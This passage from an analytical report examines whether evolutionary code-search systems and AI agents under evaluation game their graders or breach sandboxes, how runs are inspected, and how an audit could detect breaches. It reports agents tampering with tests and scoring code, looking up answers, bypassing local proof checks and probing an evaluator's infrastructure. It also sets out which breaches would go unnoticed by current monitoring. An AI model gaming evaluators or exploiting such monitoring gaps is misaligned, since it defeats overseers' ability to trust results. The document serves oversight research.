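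On another reading, the argument does not apply to either system, because people supply the goal and the problem usually contains no people to deceive or overpower. Yudkowsky's possible exception for mathematics supports this view, as does the Utrecht post's point that an optimiser has a goal only relative to its search space. If so, a clean record in combinatorics is no more evidence about a laboratory AI than a chess program's record is about a robot.

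However, who supplies the goal is a poor test of whether the argument applies to a system. Developers also give persistent agents their tasks, and Omohundro's robot got its love of chess from its designers. If a human-supplied goal were enough to exclude a system, the argument would apply to almost nothing. Whether the domain excludes people is a better test, but AlphaEvolve does not always pass it. In the guard puzzle, the search learned to manipulate language models that stood in for people. The claim could also become impossible to test if every well-behaved system turns out to lie outside its scope, so its proponents should say in advance which systems it covers.

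The exploits allow a third reading, in which the record supports the claim. AlphaEvolve's search exploited coarse grids, generous tolerances and easily misled language models. In OpenEvolve, where only a comment marked the evolve block, the search went outside it. The searches got around constraints about as far as their means allowed, as one would expect if a search treats a constraint like any other obstacle. A proponent of this reading could add that the breaches absent from the record would require only wider reach and a score that rewards them.

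This goes further than the evidence, because we would expect any simple optimiser to find exploits too. Most of the exploits also needed only one lucky or clever edit, whereas an escape would probably need several steps, with no improvement in score until the last.

For shutdown and escape, the scope reading seems the best of the three, mainly because the scores did not reward avoiding shutdown and the programs may have had no way to escape. For evaluators, the record supports the narrow prediction that strong search finds flaws in whatever measures it. Both judgements are weak evidence about a system that remembers its actions and can choose the next one based on the last.

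### Agents under pressure to score

Persistent agents in evaluations face a similar pressure, since an automatic grader scores their work. NIST quotes findings from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on evaluations of software development and AI research in 2025. The models tried, often successfully, to raise their scores by tampering with the evaluator, which meant changing the tests or the scoring code, or by getting access to the answers used to check their work.

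NIST also lists cases in which models looked up benchmark answers online. The evaluation company Scale AI found that blocking access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, lowered performance by about 15%. In other cases on NIST's list, agents working on old software bugs searched a project's version history for information about its later state. NIST counts a case as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that. The same standard is used here for AlphaEvolve, so the behaviours are comparable even if their causes differ.

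A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked Hugging Face. METR's investigation, published in August, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. By the definitions used here, this was a containment breach. It also resembles the start of many exploits in AlphaEvolve, where knowing how the evaluator worked helped to raise the score, except that the OpenAI agents sought the information on another organisation's computers.

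It is tempting to put the contrast down to persistence, but the systems differ in at least five ways.

| | AlphaEvolve run | Agents in these evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | earlier programs, their scores and sometimes the best object | the agent's own actions and their results; in July 2026, also messages from other agents |
| Tools | the mutation model writes edits, and the evaluator runs the code | the agent runs code itself and reads the output |
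| Network access | depends on the sandbox, and is not on public record at Google DeepMind | internet access in some tests; the agents of July 2026 were supposed to be isolated |
| Training | results of the run do not change the model | often reinforcement learning on long tasks before the evaluation |
| Model generation | Gemini 2.0 for the first published results | leading models of 2025 and 2026 |

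Memory and tools probably matter most when a route has several steps and only the last affects the score. A candidate program must contain all the steps, whereas an agent that reads the output of each command can tell whether a step worked, keep it and try the next. If there are five steps and the model has a 1 in 100 chance of getting each one right, the search loop needs about ten billion samples on average and the agent needs about 500 attempts. To have this advantage, the agent needs a record of what it has done and a way to test the next idea, but it doesn't need to want to survive.

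Differences between model generations could explain part of the contrast. NIST describes a study by Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic researchers, who built versions of common benchmarks that no model could pass honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. To separate the effect of the model from that of persistence, researchers would have to give the same model the same task once as a mutation model and once as a persistent agent, with equal access to the evaluator.

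### Agent teams with an outside verifier

By November 2026, Google DeepMind had combined persistent agents with an exact verifier. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) had teams of Gemini 4 agents try to reduce the resources that quantum algorithms need. Today's quantum computers are too small to run most of these algorithms, and ordinary computers cannot simulate them, so an evaluator that measures performance would be of little use. The researchers required a proof in Lean that each program was correct and a second proof of the resources it would need.

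For their three scientific simulations, the measure of resource use was the number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, multiplied by the number of T gates, which are especially resource-intensive operations. In a simulation for fusion research, the agents reduced the number of qubits from 5,650 to 4,338 and total resource use by a factor of 11.8. In the other two simulations, resource use fell by factors of 8.2 and 2.5. Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) points out that these figures come from the company and that its announcement mentions no independent evaluation. Outsiders can rerun the proofs, though, because Google DeepMind has published the specifications and the verified solutions.

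These teams have most of what AlphaEvolve's programs lack. They can run simulations, use remote computing clusters and edit any file in their workspace. A shared wiki stores the best verified solution, reusable pieces of proof and notes on failed ideas. Every four hours, the teams meet in an online forum to criticise one another's proposals. Across the three simulations, once both channels were in use, 15% of the cost reduction came from ideas in the wiki or shared files, 24% from the forum and the remaining 61% from within the teams. One note on a dead end stopped two proposals from other teams. A database of high-scoring programs would not easily provide this kind of information about failures.

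An agent that can edit every file can also change the theorem it is supposed to prove. If the specification allows an error of 0.01, for example, the agent could raise the limit to 1 and prove a much easier statement about a lower-cost circuit. To prevent this, Shirobokov and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the specification outside the agents' environment, separate from the copy agents can edit, and replay each submission in a clean sandbox. The verifier confirms that the theorems and all the definitions behind them are unchanged, that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms, and that the proven cost equals the claimed one.

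The precaution proved useful. Some candidates bypassed the Lean checks in the agents' own workspace, and others relied on inaccurate cost estimates. The outside verifier and criticism from other teams filtered these out. Bypassing a local check is close to evaluator tampering, and the agents in this system had the access to do it.

Other candidates exploited the specification itself. One loophole was in the rule for counting Toffoli gates, which are three-qubit operations normally counted in T gates. The candidates lowered the official count without improving the circuit. Freezing the specification cannot prevent this, because the proof is valid for the rule as written. The researchers and agent teams had to notice the problem and revise the rule, much as Georgiev and colleagues had done with their graph evaluator.

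These agents also come closer than AlphaEvolve's programs to having something to lose from a shutdown. According to Infobae, costs kept falling until the experiment ended as the teams found better ideas, so a team with an unfinished proof could have expected a better result with more time. Shirobokov and colleagues describe no attempt to prolong a run, but their verifier examines only the submissions and would not have revealed one.

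## How closely the runs were inspected

The clean records of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve may likewise be due to gaps in checking. Some candidate programs may have attempted to access things outside their sandbox when nobody could have noticed. How plausible that is depends on what people looked at during the runs and what they kept afterwards.

### What the two teams published

Romera-Paredes and colleagues published the full code of the programs behind FunSearch's discoveries. Their account of the method and the cap set searches describes no evaluator exploit, sandbox violation or safety test. They present the evaluator as a guard against "confabulations and incorrect ideas", so the danger they had in mind was mistakes by the language model.

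FunSearch also kept no failed programs, so much of the evidence an investigator would want was lost. If a program crashed because the sandbox blocked its access to a file, FunSearch would have discarded it along with the programs that contained typing errors.

The AlphaEvolve white paper has similar gaps. Novikov and colleagues published the constructions, the code to check them, and every change AlphaEvolve made to its matrix multiplication program. They mention no release of run logs or rejected programs, and they report no exploits, sandbox violations or safety tests. The main limitation they name is that AlphaEvolve needs an automatic evaluator. In the acknowledgements, they thank several people for reviewing each of the four engineering applications, including data-centre scheduling, but do not say whether the reviewers looked beyond the final code and its results.

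The white paper doesn't mention exploits, but Georgiev and colleagues described a series of them later the same year. At least some of these probably happened before the white paper appeared, because the two papers cover several of the same problems and share some authors. If the white paper left out behaviour that users now call frequent, the absence of sandbox violations from it is also weak evidence that none occurred.

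Google DeepMind probably holds much more information about the runs than it has published. AlphaEvolve's database stores programs with their scores and outputs. Somebody could use it to search the source code of old runs, but the outputs do not record which files a program opened or which machines it tried to contact.

### What users see during a run

An AlphaEvolve run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs, which are often thousands of lines long. If a run produced 30,000 programs of 1,000 lines each, someone who reads 500 lines an hour would need 60,000 hours to read them all, or about 30 years of full-time work. If each edit changed 20 lines, reading only the edits would take the same person 1,200 hours, or about seven months.

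Users therefore rely on a dashboard, which Bäuerle and colleagues describe. It shows how many programs AlphaEvolve has generated, how many have run and how many have failed. One chart shows the best score so far, and another shows the number of new best programs over time. Users can also browse the tree of programs, sort a table of them by score or read a summary written by a language model. When they select a program, they see the object it produced, often as a picture, and a short description of its strategy.

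The mathematicians in the study mostly judged their runs by the score chart, the objects and the pictures. They checked a new run several times on the first day and then about once a day, sometimes less. Bäuerle and colleagues say that reviewing a program of more than 1,000 lines is an inefficient way to diagnose progress. They also say that the written summaries described each strategy only vaguely but helped users decide which programs to examine more closely.

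This is a sensible way to look for mathematics, and it can reveal an exploit when a picture looks wrong or a score is too good. It would almost never reveal an attempt to open a network connection. Even the count of failed programs would be a poor clue, because it is meant to confirm that a run is still working, and runs can stall for ordinary reasons, such as another system taking over the machines.

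The study's telemetry covered every experiment, but the researchers do not mention logging sandbox violations or system calls (a program's requests to the operating system). They mention a sandbox where users tested their code before a full run, but not what it blocked or whether it recorded refused requests.

The study also covers only part of AlphaEvolve's use. About 150 people a month were using the system inside Google by the time the 11 outside mathematicians took part. Bäuerle and colleagues drew on experience with internal users in designing the dashboard, but they give no count of those users' runs or of the exploits in them.

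### Why exploits surface and other acts do not

The search loop makes evaluator exploits easier to notice, because an exploit raises a program's score and moves the program to the top of the ranking, where users look first. The ranking doesn't help users notice an act that leaves the score unchanged.

| What the candidate program does | Effect on its score | Where it ends up | What would reveal it |
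|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits the evaluator | rises | top of the ranking | a look at the best program or its output |
| Tries to reach the network, is blocked and crashes | no valid score | among the failed programs | its error message |
| Tries to reach the network, is blocked and carries on | none | among the ordinary programs | a log of blocked requests |
| Reaches the network but gains nothing | none | among the ordinary programs | a log of network traffic |
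| Obtains extra computing power and finds a better object | rises | top of the ranking | the program's code or a log |

The case in the third row doesn't require cunning, because programmers often tell a program to ignore an error and continue, and a language model may do the same out of habit. A candidate program could try to download a table of known results, fail, and then run an ordinary search. Its score would be about the same as its parent's, or perhaps slightly lower because waiting for the connection would use up some of its time. A lower score would move it further from the part of the ranking that people read.

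The program in the last row does reach the top. But as with the 593 spheres, checking the object would not reveal the extra computing power. The user would have to read the code or notice that the program did more work than its time limit should allow.

We would therefore expect many reports of exploits and none of breaches even if harmless, blocked attempts at breaches were fairly common. The lack of reported breaches is better evidence against breaches that raised the score, because people examine the winning programs, especially before publishing or deploying them.

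### How much a sample can rule out

Suppose an auditor picks 100 programs at random from a run of 30,000, reads them carefully and finds no violation. If a share p of all the programs contained one, the probability of finding none in the sample would be (1 − p)^100. The largest p that keeps this probability at 5% or more comes from

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.03

The auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most about 3% of the programs contain a violation, which would be up to about 900 programs in a run of 30,000.

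Finding rarer violations takes far more reading.

| Programs with a violation, out of 30,000 | Programs to read for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 900 | about 100 |
| 100 | about 880 |
| 10 | about 7,800 |
| 1 | 28,500 |

The last row follows from the sampling. A single violation is equally likely to be in any of the programs, so an auditor must read 95% of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. Violations that raise the score are easier to find, because the search loop copies them into many descendants. An isolated attempt that brought no benefit and left no descendants is hard to find.

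These figures also assume that the reader recognises every violation. If the reader recognises only half of them, up to 5.9% of the programs, or nearly 1,800 in the run, could contain a violation even if the reader finds none in a sample of 100.

Users read the highest-scoring programs rather than a random sample. Suppose 300 of the 30,000 programs contain a violation that has no effect on the score. A user who reads the top 20 has an 82% chance of seeing none of them. If instead ten programs exploit the evaluator and fill the top ten places, reading the top program is enough to find an exploit, while a random sample of 100 would miss all ten about 97% of the time. Reading the top-ranked programs is therefore a good way to find exploits, but finding them gives no assurance about violations that do not affect the score.

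The same calculation applies to whole runs. Suppose nobody noticed a breach in 2,300 experiments. If people would have noticed every breach, the true rate is probably below 0.13%, or three in 2,300. If they would have noticed only one breach in ten, up to 30 of the experiments could have contained one, and if only one in a hundred, up to 300. Nobody has published an estimate of the share of breaches that people would notice in AlphaEvolve's runs, so the number of experiments alone is weak evidence that breaches are rare.

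### An outside look at 10,672 evolved programs

Researchers outside Google have examined the complete output of similar systems. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, collected 121 runs from four open frameworks: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA and EvoX. The runs covered six mathematical problems in Python and ten programming-contest problems in C++. They used five language models and lasted 100 iterations each. The published dataset, EvoTrace, contains 10,672 programs with their full source code, prompts, scores, error messages and execution logs.

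They traced each run's best program back to the starting program and found a median of six steps for the mathematical problems and four for the contest problems. A typical run produced about 100 programs, so someone who read the best program and all its ancestors would see fewer than a tenth of them.

If a team deletes a suspicious program, it probably cannot get it back by rerunning the search. For 36 programs that set a new best score, Pelleriti and colleagues sent the saved prompt to a language model ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran and typically reached about three quarters of the original score, but almost never matched the original program exactly.

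Deleted code also tends to return. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the language models added resembled lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, often only five iterations before. The abstract describes these lines as byte-identical, but according to the appendix, the figure also counts lines that differ in numbers, comments or spacing. The share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Deleting an exploit from one program is therefore a weak remedy, because the same few lines may come back unless the evaluator rejects them.

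The contest organisers had a private set of test cases, which made it possible to test for overfitting on the contest problems. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 combinations of framework and problem on these cases. In nine, the public score had improved during the run while performance on the private cases got worse. The score chart showed only the improvement. Six of the declines were small, but three exceeded 200 points on the contest's rating scale, and the largest was 1,995.

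Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model label every edit the systems made with one or more of nine types, such as bug fix, efficiency or pruning. Its labels exactly matched a person's on 74.5% of 200 sampled edits. The most common type was a change to numerical settings. On the mathematical problems, such tuning could often replace the later part of a run. When the researchers adjusted only the numbers in 15 unfinished programs, with 24 evaluations each, 13 did at least as well as the run's final best program.

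An auditor could use this result to skip edits that change only numbers, because those edits cannot add a network request. But about two thirds of the edits had more than one label, so the auditor would still have to inspect most of them.

Edits that added or removed an outside library were the most likely to raise the score. Their odds of an improvement were about 3.6 times those of other edits, but there were only 104 of them, and the human check did not support the model's labels for this type. In the published example, the new libraries were ordinary tools for numerical optimisation. However, Python programs also usually gain access to files, other processes and the network by importing libraries. If imports often raise the score, a search loop will favour programs that use them, so an audit should record which libraries are imported.

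EvoTrace cannot give a rate of circumvention. Pelleriti and colleagues mention "evaluator-specific hacks" as one way in which a program can differ from its ancestors, but none of their nine types covers them. They would probably have classed the deletion of `[-k:]` in the cache experiment as pruning or a local refinement, and counted it as a successful edit because it raised the score. Their records include error messages, which might reveal some refused requests, but no logs of system calls or network traffic.

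The dataset's coverage is also uneven. All 1,708 rejected programs come from GEPA, and the other three frameworks have none on record. Pelleriti and colleagues left out any run they could not replay with its original evaluator. This is reasonable for their purpose, but a program that damaged or altered its evaluator might have made its run impossible to replay.

### What open systems and checked results can show

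OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve are open source, so outsiders can read the search loop's code and add whatever logging they want, which they cannot do with AlphaEvolve. Poudel and colleagues could trace the exploit they found to a missing check in OpenEvolve because the code was public. But AlphaEvolve may well reject the edits that OpenEvolve accepted. The systems also select programs differently. ShinkaEvolve, for example, rejects programs that are too similar to earlier ones, which could affect how often a failed attempt recurs.

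Other mathematicians have independently confirmed AlphaEvolve's published matrix multiplication algorithms by converting them into versions with simpler numbers, which would have failed if the algorithms were false. The conversions don't show how rejected programs behaved during the runs, because they would have succeeded even if thousands of those programs had tried to open network connections.

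### What an adequate audit would involve

An adequate audit would begin with a log of system calls. A program must go through the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network, however its code is written, so the log is harder to evade than a list of forbidden words. The log should include refused requests and be kept outside the sandbox, where a candidate program cannot erase it. Ordinary programs make many harmless calls, for example to load a library, so the auditor would first record the calls made by the user's starting program and then look for new kinds.

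System calls would not reveal all tampering. For example, the two lines that replaced `grader.score` in an earlier example change the evaluator in memory without making a system call. To catch this, the auditor could rescore the programs with a fresh copy of the evaluator in a separate process and investigate any whose scores differ.

The auditor would also need to keep every proposal, including programs that crashed, ran out of time or contained edits that the system rejected. The mutation model's explanations are worth keeping too, since they can reveal a plan, as they did in the guard puzzle. Storage is not an obstacle, since 30,000 programs of 1,000 lines take up 1.2 gigabytes at 40 bytes a line.

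Logs alone cannot show how the search would behave if it had a way out, because most runs may offer none. For that, researchers would have to plant loopholes. They could extend the controlled test suggested earlier to three conditions, with several runs of each:

- The evaluator has a known flaw.
- The evaluator is sound, but a file outside the permitted folder contains a better solution, and the sandbox lets programs read it.
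- The evaluator is sound and the file is out of reach.

The second condition would distinguish between the two readings of AlphaEvolve's exploits. If the exploits are only specification errors, the programs should mostly not use the file, but if the exploits are part of a more general behaviour, some programs should find and use it. The researchers could also vary the number of steps needed to reach the file, to measure how much extra steps protect it.

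This would not take many runs. If none of 20 runs used the file, the true rate would probably be below 14%, and 60 clean runs would lower that limit to about 5%. Two clean runs would be strong evidence against a hypothesis that predicts use of the file in 90% of runs, since they would have only a 1% chance of occurring if it were true. The cost could be low on some mathematical problems, although stronger models and slower evaluators would raise it considerably.

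Auditors should also test their own methods. They could insert 50 programs with harmless, known violations into the records and count how many they find through logs and manual review. If they find 40, the detection rate is about 80%, and they can use that figure to correct the limits calculated above. Violations that nobody anticipated would probably be harder to find than the inserted ones, so 80% would be an optimistic estimate.

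Finally, the audit should publish its rates with a clear denominator. For exploits, a useful figure would be the share of problems on which the best program cheated in the first run, before anyone repaired the evaluator. For breaches, it would be the share of runs that used a route out, of the runs where one was available and would have raised the score. A count of every program with an exploit would be misleading, because hundreds of programs can inherit one successful exploit.

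Novikov and colleagues, Bäuerle and colleagues, and Pelleriti and colleagues describe no audit of this kind, and neither does the FunSearch team in its account of its method. EvoTrace comes closest in its record-keeping, and anyone can search its programs for code that opens files or uses the network. Google DeepMind could do the same with the program trees it logged for the 2,300 experiments in its user study. Such a search could count the attempts written into the code, but without a log of system calls it could not show which succeeded.
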